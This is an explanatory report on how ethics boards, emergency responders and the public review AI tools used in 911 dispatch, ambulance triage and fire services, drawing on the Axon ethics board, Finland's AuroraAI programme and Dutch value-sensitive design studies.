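# How ethics boards, responders and the public review AI for emergency response

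## What AI does in emergency response and who reviews it

Emergency services use artificial intelligence (AI), here meaning software that recognises speech, images or patterns in data, to handle calls, assess patients, look for missing people and forecast disasters. Most of these tools advise a person, but some now deal with callers directly. Emergency services, their suppliers and the public disagree about who should judge whether the tools are safe, fair and lawful. One candidate is an ethics board, a standing group that advises an organisation on whether and how to build or use a technology, though most such boards cannot veto decisions.

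### From the call to the hospital

An emergency response usually begins with a telephone call to a dispatcher, who takes the call, decides what help to send, or does both. Much of the AI used at this stage does clerical work. In *How Is AI Being Integrated Into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists transcription, noise reduction and keyword alerts among the uses. Fairfax County is adding live transcription and translation, according to *Celebrating the Professionals Who Answer the Call* (Roth, 2026). Axon, which makes the Taser stun weapon, has bought two suppliers of 911 software, Prepared and Carbyne, and claims in paid content that more than 1,000 centres in 49 states use Prepared. Clerical errors can still do harm, since a wrong house number sends the crew to the wrong door. A dispatcher can check a transcript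 against what she heard, but she can't check a translation that way unless she speaks the caller's language.

Many 911 calls are not emergencies, and short-staffed centres have started to give those calls to AI, as Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reported. TechRadar's *AI is coming to 911 dispatch centers* describes a voice assistant, made by Aurelian, that introduces itself as automated and asks why the person is calling. If the call is about loud music or a petty theft, the assistant asks follow-up questions, completes a report and sends it to the right department. Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts plans to phase in a similar multilingual system, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). Arlington County, Virginia, wants to relieve a centre with 53 full-time staff,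 and the county's operations manager explained its approach in Kane's *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*.

AI can save call-takers a lot of work. *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), credits AI with cutting non-emergency call volume by up to 40% at one centre, Jeffcom 911, and by 36% on average in Monterey County, California. An earlier NTIA page, *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Monterey's AI system received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them without a call-taker, at a cost of $1,000 a month or less. These figures measure workload, so a reviewer would also want to know how many of the 2,920 callers got what they needed and whether any of them had an emergency.

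Software can identify some cardiac arrests during emergency calls. In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and a dispatcher who recognises this can talk the caller through chest compressions. Dispatchers fail to recognise up to 25% of arrests outside hospital during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review of 56 studies by Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025). In one of those studies, a retrospective analysis of 108,607 calls in Copenhagen, software identified 84.1% of arrests, with a median time of 44 seconds, while dispatchers identified 72.5%, with a median of 54 seconds.

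A randomised trial covering 169,049 calls then tested such software with dispatchers at work. Dispatchers who received its alerts recognised 93.1% of confirmed cardiac arrests, compared with 90.5% for those who worked as usual. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance could account for it, and Puticiu and colleagues seem too generous in treating the result as validation. The software on its own was again more sensitive than the dispatchers, so a tool can evidently be better than a person at a task without making that person much better at it.

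Such a tool can miss a real cardiac arrest or raise a false alarm by flagging a call that doesn't involve one. Because few calls involve a cardiac arrest, even an accurate tool produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls involve cardiac arrests, and the tool flags 84 of those calls and 2% of the other 9,900. The dispatcher then sees 282 alerts, of which 198 are false.

Dispatchers also perform triage, sorting patients or calls by urgency when a service cannot attend to all of them at once. Software can recommend how urgently to respond, or suggest a nurse line, which takes less urgent callers by phone instead of sending an ambulance immediately. An advisory prompt is a message in which an AI tool suggests an action that the human may ignore. According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), Seattle's fire department has used AI on live 911 medical calls since 2023, four years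 after a memo about possible bias over accents, disabilities and race.

When the ambulance crew reaches the patient, AI can help read the electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity. Puticiu and colleagues report that a system in central Taiwan, which checked traces from ambulances for one serious type of heart attack, cut the wait for a diagnosis from 113 seconds to 37. The hospital can then prepare to reopen the blocked artery while the patient is still on the way.

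Fires, floods and searches also need a commander to direct crews over a wide area. Search teams can send up drones and use image-recognition software to mark shapes or patches of heat that may be a person, so that searchers know where to look first. Other models forecast floods or the spread of wildfires. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a European evidence review, finds that AI does best at data-heavy, familiar tasks of this sort. It is an open research question whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can effectively support emergency management, according to *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND.

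Hospitals triage patients again on arrival. One tool in the review by Puticiu and colleagues, the Trauma Outcomes Predictor, estimates an injured older patient's risk of dying in hospital. Across more than 260,000 patients, its C-statistic was between 0.83 and 0.92. The C-statistic is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Even a very good ranking does not settle who should get the last intensive-care bed, because the patient most likely to die may not be the one the bed would help most.

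### How many services use it

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on 3 December 2026 that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure comes from the State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff. The 42% combines centres that are only evaluating a product with those that rely on one every night, and the 740 respondents do not necessarily represent 740 centres. How well the figure describes the country also depends on who ran the survey and how they found respondents, since people interested in AI are more likely to answer questions about it.

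In 2025, NENA, the professional association for 911, and the vendor Carbyne surveyed 1,379 people. EMS1's *AI seen as lifeline as 911 centers report rising burnout* reported that 86% were at least somewhat comfortable with AI assisting in call-taking and 74% of centres had vacancies, but only 4% used automated screening tools. Among centres that already had AI, about a quarter used it to transcribe and 19% to translate, while 10% were piloting it for triage, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*. Carbyne sells this kind of software, so the 86% figure deserves some caution.

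About half of the fire chiefs in a survey discussed in FireRescue1's *Strategic Scan insights* (2026) plan to use AI in administration or operations, and they worry about accuracy, ethics and the lack of policy. PowerDMS's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI*, a 2026 press release on a survey of 1,975 public safety staff, gives some support to the worry about policy. In that survey, 23% of staff used AI in their daily work and half of the agencies had no AI policy. PowerDMS sells policy management software and so has an interest in that finding, but the chiefs' concern is consistent with it.

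### What sets emergencies apart for a reviewer

A committee cannot meet during an emergency call to review what the AI does. Dispatchers in Copenhagen, for example, typically took 54 seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest. The committee has to either approve a general rule beforehand, for cases nobody has seen yet, or review the call afterwards.

Consent is also harder to obtain in an emergency than in a clinic, where a patient can ask about the software, refuse it or find another doctor. Someone calling 911 because their father has collapsed can do none of these things and has no other emergency service to call, and the father, who bears the risk, is not on the line. A flawed system therefore cannot be excused, as flawed products usually are, on the grounds that customers chose it and can leave.

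Grave errors are also rare, which makes changes in their number hard to detect locally. Puticiu and colleagues cite an estimate that European ambulance services attend roughly 50 to 55 cardiac arrests outside hospital per 100,000 inhabitants, a rate usually given per year. If dispatchers in a town of 100,000 missed a quarter of these, they would miss about 13 a year. A number that small ordinarily varies by about three in either direction, so if a new tool prevented two or three misses, the improvement would be indistinguishable from chance. A tool that worked badly for callers with a strong accent could likewise be used in such a town for years before the local figures showed the problem.

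Ambulances are also scarce. One sent to a false alarm cannot respond to another emergency, so the error may harm someone else whose own call the tool handled correctly. A reviewer who studies only the calls that the tool flagged will miss this harm.

### How much the human does

Reviewers usually sort tools by three levels of human involvement. With a human "in the loop", a person approves each action before it happens. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", nobody takes part in the individual case. A cardiac arrest alert that a dispatcher may accept or dismiss has a human in the loop. A voice assistant that takes noise complaints has a human on the loop if a supervisor follows the calls and can break in, and out of the loop if nobody does. The level applies to each action, so one product can have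 several. For example, software may transcribe every call unsupervised but need a dispatcher's approval before anyone sends an ambulance.

Emergency services often promise that a named person, not the tool, has the final say. This safeguard depends on that person's readiness to disagree with the tool. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, can make approval a habit. A dispatcher who has sat through 198 false alarms may instead dismiss a correct alert.

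### Who can say yes or no

The bodies that may review a tool differ most in what they can stop. A regulator can keep a product within its remit off the market or attach conditions to it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has that power over software that counts as a medical device, but much call-centre software may not count as one. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that prioritise emergency calls or triage emergency patients as high-risk, which brings extra legal duties. A regulator does not decide whether a particular town should buy a permitted tool.

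An elected council controls the budget and, where it has the legal power, can ban a technology or require a vote before anyone uses it. But councillors can seldom judge a claim about accuracy without help, and the purchase may never come before them. Monterey's system cost $1,000 a month or less, which in many places would not come to a vote.

An ambulance service's medical director, the physician responsible for its clinical protocols, can typically refuse changes to the questions dispatchers ask or to which patients go to a nurse line, but has no authority over police surveillance or the terms of a software contract. A research ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) can forbid a study on people. US rules also let it waive individual consent for some emergency research, on strict conditions that can include consulting the community first. The committee reviews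 only research, so a service can usually buy a tool and use it in normal operations without the committee's approval, even if a study of the same tool would need it.

A privacy office examines what data a tool collects, who sees it and how long the service keeps it. An in-house officer may only advise, while a data protection authority in Europe can order an organisation to stop. Neither is responsible for checking whether the tool misses heart attacks. An ethics board has the widest remit of all these bodies but usually the least power. It can ask whether a product should exist at all, as Axon's board did about Taser-equipped drones, but the company or service can ignore its view.

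Any of these reviewers may ask for an impact assessment, a written account of a tool's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. Ideally, the service would complete and publish it before using the tool. Ethical review can also start earlier, while the tool is being designed. In co-design, developers design the tool with the people who will use it or be affected by it. In value-sensitive design, they identify the values the tool affects and turn them into design requirements. For example, a concern for fairness might become a limit on how much the rate of missed emergencies can differ between callers with different accents.

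People hold four competing positions on how to use these bodies and methods. Supporters of independent ethics boards want outsiders with a wide remit to examine a tool before a company or service commits to it. Advocates of design with responders think the ethical choices lie in alert thresholds, screens and procedures, so dispatchers and crews should help make them. Those who favour public approval think the people who will depend on a tool, or their elected representatives, should decide on it after a published assessment. Defenders of the services' own authority argue that chiefs and medical directors already answer for these decisions, know the work, and should not have to delay using a useful tool while a committee deliberates.

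## The case for independent ethics boards

People who build or buy a tool tend to judge it by how well it does the job they want done. Supporters of ethics boards argue that outsiders will notice harms that a vendor or an emergency service has no particular reason to look for, especially harms to people who never chose the tool. They add that advice is easiest to follow before a product exists, when a company can drop an idea after a few meetings. Later, dropping it would mean giving up engineers' work and customers' orders.

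Both arguments appear throughout the Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). The board reviewed tools for police officers, not dispatchers or ambulance crews, but its report explains in unusual detail how an ethics board works. In early meetings, Axon said it could not dictate how police forces used its products or feasibly patrol misuse. Board members replied that the company already controlled some of that use and could design products that were hard to misuse and easy to audit. They also told Axon that its real customer was the community a police force serves. A sales department would be unlikely to reach that view on its own, since communities don't sign the contracts.

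The members argued that companies should govern themselves to some degree because legislatures and courts react slowly. They did not think a board could replace the law, and in the same report they called on governments to regulate face recognition.

### Who sat on Axon's board

Axon founded the board in April 2018 to advise it on AI, not to approve products. It was to meet twice a year, according to Biometric Update's *Axon creates AI-focused ethics board*. By June 2019 it had eleven members, with backgrounds that included computer science, privacy, policing and civil liberties. Axon offered each member travel costs, $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of the two full meetings. Some members declined the meeting fee or gave it to charity.

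Axon picked the first members of its ethics board, and a company that picks its own critics may pick mild ones. On 26 April 2018, about 40 civil rights and civil liberties groups wrote to the new board, which later printed their letter in its first report. They warned that the process would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities, including survivors of police violence. They also wanted the board to review all of Axon's digital products and to declare real-time face recognition on body cameras unethical, whatever the safeguards.

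Axon invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined, some partly because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. The board's makeup therefore reflected the refusals of some of Axon's strongest critics as well as the company's own choices. Existing members later suggested new ones and the board ratified them, which gave Axon less control over membership but made members worry that the board would perpetuate itself. By 2019 the board said it had "at least one member from affected communities" and conceded that it was not as diverse as it should be. This fell well short of the request, made in a letter, to put those communities at the centre.

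### How a review runs

A review began when Axon brought an idea to the Axon AI Ethics Board. The company had accepted six operating principles, written as promises to the board. Under one of them, Axon would let the board discuss, before launch, any new AI application or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks. Axon judged which products met that description, so the board might never see a product that the company thought harmless. A review before launch can also come very late. The board asked to be involved before design work started, and in one case its members learned about a product only shortly before the meeting to discuss it.

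Axon had promised the board that it would explain the logic of its algorithms and how people might misuse them, describe the training data and its possible biases, list every input, and set out its security measures. Members sent detailed written questions to engineers and product managers, and they reported that Axon always supplied the information they asked for. But a board that depends on the company's answers can only follow up on what it knows to ask about. Axon's presentations also filled so much of the first two meetings that members had little time to talk to each other. After that, the company began sending briefings and short videos in advance.

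The Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University School of Law, did much of the preparation. Its director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board, and its staff drafted agendas and helped write the report. Axon chose the centre for this work, then asked the other board members whether they objected, and none did. Axon paid the centre $20,000 towards its costs.

To deliberate, members used a product evaluation framework with four steps:

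1. Describe one use of the technology, without settling the details of the design.
2. Assess the benefits. What specific problem would the product solve, how big is the problem, how certain is it that the technology would help, and would the benefits be evenly spread?
3. Assess the costs. Could people use the product in other ways, would it lead to more arrests, what would happen to personal data, and would some groups fare worse than others?
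4. Look for design features that keep the benefits and reduce the costs.

A review could repeat these steps several times, or end at the second if nobody could identify a meaningful benefit. The members did not expect the framework to calculate an answer, because reasonable people weigh such drawbacks differently.

One of the board's test cases was a driver who has forgotten her licence. An officer with a face recognition camera might identify her at the roadside and spare her a trip to the station. Members saw a real benefit, but they did not know how often this situation arises. Those with police backgrounds asked around and heard that it might be fairly common. The board then considered requiring the driver's consent, but doubted that this would protect her, since people often don't feel free to refuse a police officer. It found it more promising to have the system require a spoken reason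 or a supervisor's approval for each scan. A camera's battery could not support face scanning through a whole shift, so the officer would probably have to trigger each scan anyway.

Reviewers could apply the same steps to a tool that sends 911 callers to a nurse line. A service might describe the problem as too many ambulance calls. Reviewers using the framework would push it to name a public safety goal instead, such as a shorter wait for patients who need an ambulance. They would then ask whether callers who speak little English would also benefit, and whether the service might later extend the tool to patients it was not designed for.

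Critics of ethics boards doubt that outsiders know enough about the work to answer such questions, and the licence example partly supports them. Even with former police chiefs present, the board had only an informal impression of how common the problem was. It did not list dispatch or emergency medicine among its members' fields, so a board like Axon's would need help to judge a nurse line, perhaps from focus groups like those researchers have held with firefighters.

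The 2019 report does not describe a voting rule. Members usually worked towards consensus, and the whole board agreed to the report's contents. Unanimous advice is harder for a company to dismiss, but it does not show how closely divided members were or what they gave up to agree. The board later voted on Taser-equipped drones, and nine members resigned in June 2022 after Axon announced that it was developing them, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*.

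Board members could speak freely about a technology once Axon had made it public, but they had to keep their discussions confidential while it was in development, and afterwards too if Axon never produced it. The board may therefore have talked Axon out of a harmful product and been unable to tell anyone. Members defended the confidentiality agreements by saying that engineers spoke more candidly under them, which is plausible. But outsiders cannot check whether the board stopped any harmful products this way, and such cases would be the best evidence for the value of early advice.

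### Face recognition on body cameras

The board's first major subject was face recognition. Its members distinguished face matching, which compares a face with a database to find out who the person is, from software that only detects a face or follows it through a video. They objected to matching but supported using detection to blur faces before a police force releases footage.

Suppliers often advertise face matching as 99% accurate. The Axon AI Ethics Board considered such figures meaningless unless the test conditions are given, because a moving camera, poor light or a distant face can ruin the result. It preferred to look at misses and false alarms separately, and argued that the right balance between them depends on the use. In a search for a missing person with dementia, a service might accept more false alarms to reduce the risk of missing them. When police check faces against a list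 of wanted suspects, a false alarm could lead an officer to approach an innocent person and expect trouble. An emergency service faces the same choice when it sets the threshold for a cardiac arrest alert.

The board concluded that face matching was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It produced more false matches and missed more true ones for people of colour, women and young people, and the board would not reconsider until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across groups. The board also opposed any product that police forces could customise completely, and said no jurisdiction should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process. The civil rights groups had called for a permanent ban, but the board left open whether the technology could ever be justified on body cameras.

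Axon agreed on the day the report came out, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019). *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) reported that Rick Smith, the company's founder and chief executive, said face matching raised "serious ethical concerns" and had technical limits on body cameras. Axon made the promise only for "the time being", according to Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It*, and would continue its research, including work on reducing bias.

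This is the board's best-known success, though Axon probably gave up little. The company had already told board members that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product. Smith's technical doubts and the bans cities were then introducing also gave it reasons to wait. The board added a public commitment with stated conditions, which anyone could later use to judge the company.

That occasion came in December 2025, when the Edmonton Police Service announced a limited trial of body cameras with face recognition, in partnership with Axon (*Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). Friedman, a former chair of the board, objected that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and not a product launch, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald.

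Other bodies had looked at the trial, but none had clearly approved it. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that the Edmonton Police Commission had reviewed the project in September 2025 and raised no objections because it was only a proof of concept. Alberta's privacy commissioner warned that the police did not have approval. The police answered that they had to submit a privacy impact assessment but did not need permission. Axon's board had foreseen this sort of problem when it asked for democratic approval in each jurisdiction, but it could not require anyone to get that approval.

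### Licence plates and social media evidence

The board published its second report in October 2019, after Axon announced that it would enter the market for automated licence plate readers, camera systems that record the plates of passing cars. The report contains 15 recommendations, according to the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. EPIC's *Axon Ethics Board* (2019), a notice from a privacy group, includes two of them: that the public should review the readers before police use them, and that an alert alone should not be enough to justify stopping a car. An emergency service might adopt a rule similar to the second, requiring dispatchers to confirm an AI prompt with a further question before downgrading a call.

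In 2020 Axon announced Fleet 3, an in-car video system and its first product with plate recognition. After a series of meetings, the company agreed to nearly all of the board's ethical recommendations for the product, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. This is better evidence of the board's influence than the face recognition decision, because Axon wanted to sell Fleet 3 and was still building it. How much Axon conceded depends on which recommendations it declined.

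The board also had doubts about a feature that would let the public send web pages and social media posts to the police as evidence through a platform called Axon Citizen. Members worried about privacy, faked videos and the safety of people who reported police misconduct. According to the Policing Project's longer account, Axon disconnected the feature from Axon Citizen. The shorter summary in its *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report* says that Axon discontinued the feature, which would be a larger concession.

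Axon made the evaluation framework part of its product development, as the board had urged. It also appointed Regina Holloway, a former senior programme manager at the Policing Project, as vice president of community impact. Her job was to lead a coalition that would bring communities' concerns to Axon's product teams. The appointment put someone who knew the board's thinking inside the company, but it also made the board and the company a little less separate. Nearly all of this record comes from the board or the centre that staffed it. It shows that Axon took advice, but not that this made the public safer.

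### Design choices that affect independence

Several of the difficulties at Axon came from how the company had set up its board. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) examined five choices a company has to make: the board's duties, legal form, members, decision rule and resources. They had developers of the most advanced AI in mind and reasoned from examples instead of measuring how different boards performed. Their analysis still fits an emergency service fairly well, since it also has to decide how much power to give its critics.

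A board's duties might include advising the directors, overseeing product releases, helping to assess risks, reviewing how the company manages them, interpreting its ethics principles, or hearing whistleblowers. Hearing whistleblowers can strengthen a board's independence, because employees may tell it things that management has left out. Axon's board did something similar by having one member act as an ombudsperson for staff. Schuett and colleagues noted that if a board helps to assess risks, other teams may check less carefully because they expect the board to do it. A board that helped to write an assessment is also badly placed to criticise it.

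A board's legal form determines who can disband it. An internal board consists of employees, who know the organisation and can get information easily, but managers can disband it, and members may fear for their careers if they oppose a profitable product. An external board is less exposed to these pressures and can have a contract that binds the company, but it waits longer for information and understands less of what goes on inside. For example, Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the members of the Oversight Board. The board rules on content decisions at Facebook and Instagram.

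Schuett and colleagues favour a formation committee to choose the first members, and think a board is more independent if it appoints their successors. They would not let a company remove a member over the substance of a decision. The first appointments can lead to a board's closure. Google closed its external advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members. How often members meet also matters, because those who meet twice a year have to rely heavily on what the company chooses to show them.

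Decision rules that look like formalities can also weaken a board. If it needs a very large majority to act, it will tend to do nothing, and if only the company can call a meeting, the board cannot respond to an urgent problem. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, but a company that ignores them faces at worst a claim for breach of contract. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues could name only one ethics board with binding power, Meta's. Other boards have to rely on publicity or on the threat that members or employees will leave.

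Boards are slow too. Axon's board first met in April 2018 and published its advice on face recognition 14 months later. A 911 centre whose supplier adds a feature in a routine update could hardly wait that long. The board recognised that it could never vet every product, and asked the company to write checklists that engineers could use without it. An emergency service could similarly let its staff clear minor changes against rules the board had agreed beforehand, and keep full reviews for tools that affect who gets an ambulance. But staff may call a change minor to avoid the delay of a full review.

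The last of the five choices is resources. A company that pays its board directly can use the money as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as through the trust that Meta funds several years ahead. Meta's Oversight Board has $20 million a year. Few emergency services could afford anything similar, but several could share a board, which would also make it less dependent on any one of them. A board also needs money for outside experts, because without them it can only test the company's claims against the company's own data.

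### A government board and a hospital's boards

Finland tried a public ethics board in AuroraAI, a national programme meant to recommend services to people at turning points in their lives, such as starting a family or retiring. The programme raised a problem similar to one in emergency response, how to direct people to scarce help, though it was not an emergency service. Leikas, Johri and colleagues (2022), in *Governing Ethical AI Transformation*, describe a board with representatives of 15 organisations, including universities, ministries, charities, an association of technology companies and the Lutheran Church. The board held six themed meetings in 2020 and 2021 and wrote two reports for the programme's leaders.

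The board noticed at least one harm that a software team might easily have overlooked. If the system recommended mental health support too readily, it would send teenagers with ordinary troubles to services that already had waits of weeks or months, and others in greater need would wait longer. Similarly, a triage tool that is too cautious sends ambulances to minor cases and delays them for more urgent ones.

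Users or their representatives were meant to discuss ethical problems with developers and experts. Charities sat on the board, but Leikas and colleagues acknowledge that the programme did not involve users in the design. The programme's defenders said that its grander ideas were decades away and it made no sense to put them to citizens yet. The counter-argument was that those ideas were the reason for the current work, so the public should be able to judge them. The board also started late, in autumn 2020, three years after work on the concept began. Leikas and colleagues doubted that it could still change the programme's aims, and they reported open suspicions of "ethics washing", the use of ethics talk to make a project look responsible.

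AuroraAI cost €10 million and was due to go offline at the end of 2023. FCAI's *What we learned from AuroraAI* describes a panel that November at which speakers disagreed about what had gone wrong. Nina Wessberg, who co-wrote the 2022 study, said the main lesson was the need for responsible design processes. The sociologist Aaro Tupasela thought officials should have asked whether they needed AI at all, and that such ambitious projects should face scrutiny before implementation. Niko Ruostetsaari of the finance ministry dismissed the ethicists' criticisms as "dystopian fantasy", based on early plans rather than the technology the programme had developed.

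He had a point about the technology. The board had spent much of its time on a "digital twin", a detailed profile that would guide a person's choices in life. The programme instead launched an add-on to a self-assessment website for young people. According to FCAI, the add-on's AI recommended outreach youth work to everyone, whatever they answered. This complicates the argument for early advice. Plans are easy to change, but developers may never build what the board reviewed. An emergency service would therefore be wise to bring a triage tool back to its board after the trial and after any major update.

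*Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Anzabi and colleagues, 2024) describes how Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, divides the work of reviewing AI between several bodies. Patients and other community members sit on its Health Data and Technology Advisory Board. Researchers, clinicians or managers present a project, and the members give their views and concerns, guided by an evaluation framework they developed themselves. A separate board of specialists in medicine, data science, ethics and implementation examines how well a tool performs, whether the intended users want it, and whether it fits into their work. A third body, the Biomedical Ethics and AI Advisory Council, advises the leadership on policy and on risks to the institution, including risks to its reputation.

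This arrangement partly answers the complaint about operational knowledge, because it spares lay members from judging an algorithm and specialists from guessing what patients would object to. However, it is less independent than Axon's, because all three bodies advise the hospital that created them and the third looks after the hospital's reputation as well as its patients. Stroud and colleagues, who work at Mayo, describe the structure but do not present it as best practice or report whether it changed any decisions.

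Lay members could be particularly useful to an ambulance service because it cannot ask a caller's permission in the middle of a cardiac arrest. It could ask beforehand what former patients and their families would accept, including people who had trouble making themselves understood on the phone.

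## The case for settling ethics in design, with the responders who will use the tool

An ethics board relies mainly on what developers tell it about a tool. AuroraAI's board spent much of its time on a product that nobody built. Advocates of designing tools with responders think many ethical problems stay hidden until people use a tool. They want developers, responders and ethicists to look for these problems together, using prototypes, while the tool can still be changed.

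In *Designing for ethical innovation*, Liegl, Boden and colleagues draw this argument from BRIDGE, a European project that built information systems for large emergencies. A tool's effects depend on its users and circumstances as well as its software, so nobody can work them all out from a specification. For example, a map that shows a commander where each firefighter is can save lives during a fire, but it becomes a means of surveillance if managers replay it afterwards to see who hesitated. Liegl and colleagues therefore distrust ethical checklists, as a tool can satisfy every item and still cause harm that nobody thought to list.

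They also make the practical argument that systems designed without regard for how crews work often fail, citing FiReControl, a British project that failed at a cost of half a billion pounds. An emergency service may therefore want to involve crews out of self-interest, but it could then take their advice on usability while ignoring their ethical concerns.

### How value-sensitive design works

Value-sensitive design is a method for settling ethics during design. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, define values as what matters to people in their lives, with an emphasis on ethics. Designers alternate between clarifying what the values mean, studying the people and the setting, and examining what the technology makes easy or hard. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, breaks the process into steps that a team building a tool for a fire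 service could follow.

The team starts by listing the people the tool will affect. Direct stakeholders, such as dispatchers and commanders, use the tool. Indirect stakeholders, such as a family trapped in a burning house, don't use it but are affected by it. Friedman and colleagues expect designers to justify both the groups they include and those they leave out.

The team then uses interviews, scenarios, laws and professional codes to find out what these people value. Van de Poel warns against accepting every answer, because people can value things that are wrong, such as treating others differently because of their race. He also doesn't want designers to decide alone, and suggests that the stakeholders examine the values together.

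A word like "privacy" is too vague to guide a design, so the team has to define it. Van de Poel gives three definitions and shows that each would lead to a different health app. The same definitions would also lead to different sensors for firefighters. If privacy means secrecy, a sensor should record as little as possible and delete it soon. If it means control, each firefighter should choose who sees her heart rate. If it means keeping information in the setting where it belongs, the commander could see her heart rate during a fire but the personnel department never could.

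Van de Poel uses a three-level "values hierarchy" to turn a value into something an engineer can build. Each value has norms below it for how to respect it in a particular setting, and each norm has specific design requirements below it. A team can also work upwards from an existing feature by asking what it is for.

Conflicts usually appear during design. When two values collide, the team can set a minimum for each, weigh them against each other, redefine one, or look for a new design that avoids the choice. When people disagree, the team can look for "value flows", features that most of them want, and "value dams", features that some of them strongly oppose and that the team should avoid. The team then builds a prototype and tests whether it serves the intended values, even when people use it in unexpected ways. The team returns to earlier steps when it finds new problems, and it keeps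 monitoring the tool after launch because its uses and people's values change.

### The first Dutch focus groups

Researchers in the Netherlands have applied the early steps to fire services. For *Empirical Investigation of Values Affected by AI Systems for Fire Services*, Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx held three focus groups with 11 people in total. The first consisted of three incident commanders who already worked on innovation projects. Each commander listed the people an AI system might affect and its good and bad effects, and the group then discussed the effects. A specialist matched the effects to values and set them out in an ethical matrix, a grid of stakeholders and values. The commanders checked the result.

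The other two groups had four members each and together included three firefighters, two dispatchers, two incident commanders and a personnel officer. They knew less about AI, so the researchers began with a short introduction and gave them two scenarios. In one, sensors on firefighters at a burning storage tank warn the commander of stress or danger. In the other, a tanker carrying hazardous material hits a tree, and software recognises the tanker's warning signs and recommends what the dispatcher should send. Each scenario had a second version that gave the AI more independence. In the second version of the tanker scenario, for example, the system calls out the fire station itself while the dispatcher only monitors.

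The researchers sorted the participants' points into 28 codes and then 13 themes. Participants expected AI to bring mostly benefits for physical safety and psychological well-being, but they named only harms for autonomy, professional identity, informed consent, privacy and trust. They worried that superiors would use sensor data against firefighters who had departed from protocol, without knowing why they had done so. As one remedy, they suggested a personal data safe for each firefighter, who would decide who could open it and when, for example her commander if lives were at risk. They also wanted crews to keep practising without AI, so that they could cope if it failed and judge whether its advice made sense.

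The researchers wrote the second versions to bring out ethical problems, so participants' fears for their autonomy are not very surprising. The results are better evidence of what responders worry about than of how AI would affect them on balance.

### AIDA, a decision aid for Rotterdam's fire service

In *Human Values for Responsible Decision-Support for Fire Services*, Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx then studied a specific system, the AI-based Decision Aid (AIDA), which the Rotterdam-Rijnmond safety region was developing. Commanders and dispatchers were receiving drone footage, building data and other information that had not been analysed. One part of AIDA would look for people in drone video and distinguish firefighters, ambulance staff and civilians. Another would use records of past incidents to predict which vehicles and specialists a fire needs. The region also planned a new role,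 the officer digital intelligence, who would check AIDA's output and pass on what the others needed to know.

Forty fire service staff, five of them women, took part in ten sessions. They were 17 incident commanders, 19 dispatchers, three firefighters and an emergency coordinator. In each session the researchers explained AI and AIDA, presented a scenario, and asked participants to name good and bad effects on the commander, the dispatcher and the new officer. The group then discussed how to strengthen the good effects and reduce the bad ones.

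Five sessions used a scenario of a fire in an industrial building with employees missing, where AIDA picks out people in the drone footage. Four used a scenario of a fire in central Rotterdam, where procedure is to send two vehicles. AIDA predicts that one will be enough, and the new officer agrees and passes the advice to the dispatcher. The first session used a variant in which AIDA recommends which staff to call in. In a later update, *Values for Responsible AI-Based Decision-Aid for Fire Services*, Mioch, Aldewereld and colleagues explain that they drew themes from the participants' remarks instead of starting with ready-made categories, and then matched the effects to values.

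Autonomy, trust and accountability came up for both parts of AIDA, and the participants' remarks show how these values clash in practice:

- **Help and dependence.** Participants thought AIDA might become better than they were at reading a situation, and wanted to use it. But they feared losing the ability to manage without it. One asked, "Are you still sharp at the moment the system does something crazy?"
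- **Seeing people and missing everything else.** If AIDA highlights people in the footage, a commander may stop looking at the rest of it. One participant recalled the well-known video in which viewers fail to see a monkey walk across the screen.
- **The caller and the data.** Dispatchers believe the caller until something proves otherwise. They didn't know what they should do if a caller reported a raging fire and AIDA advised sending less.
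- **Blame either way.** Someone who ignores AIDA's information may face public anger when it turns out to be right. Someone who follows its advice may be no safer: "If I scale down and it is nevertheless serious, then it's my fault."
- **Information and well-being.** Video could improve decisions, but it would also show distressing scenes to staff who had never had to see them, and participants expected more post-traumatic stress.

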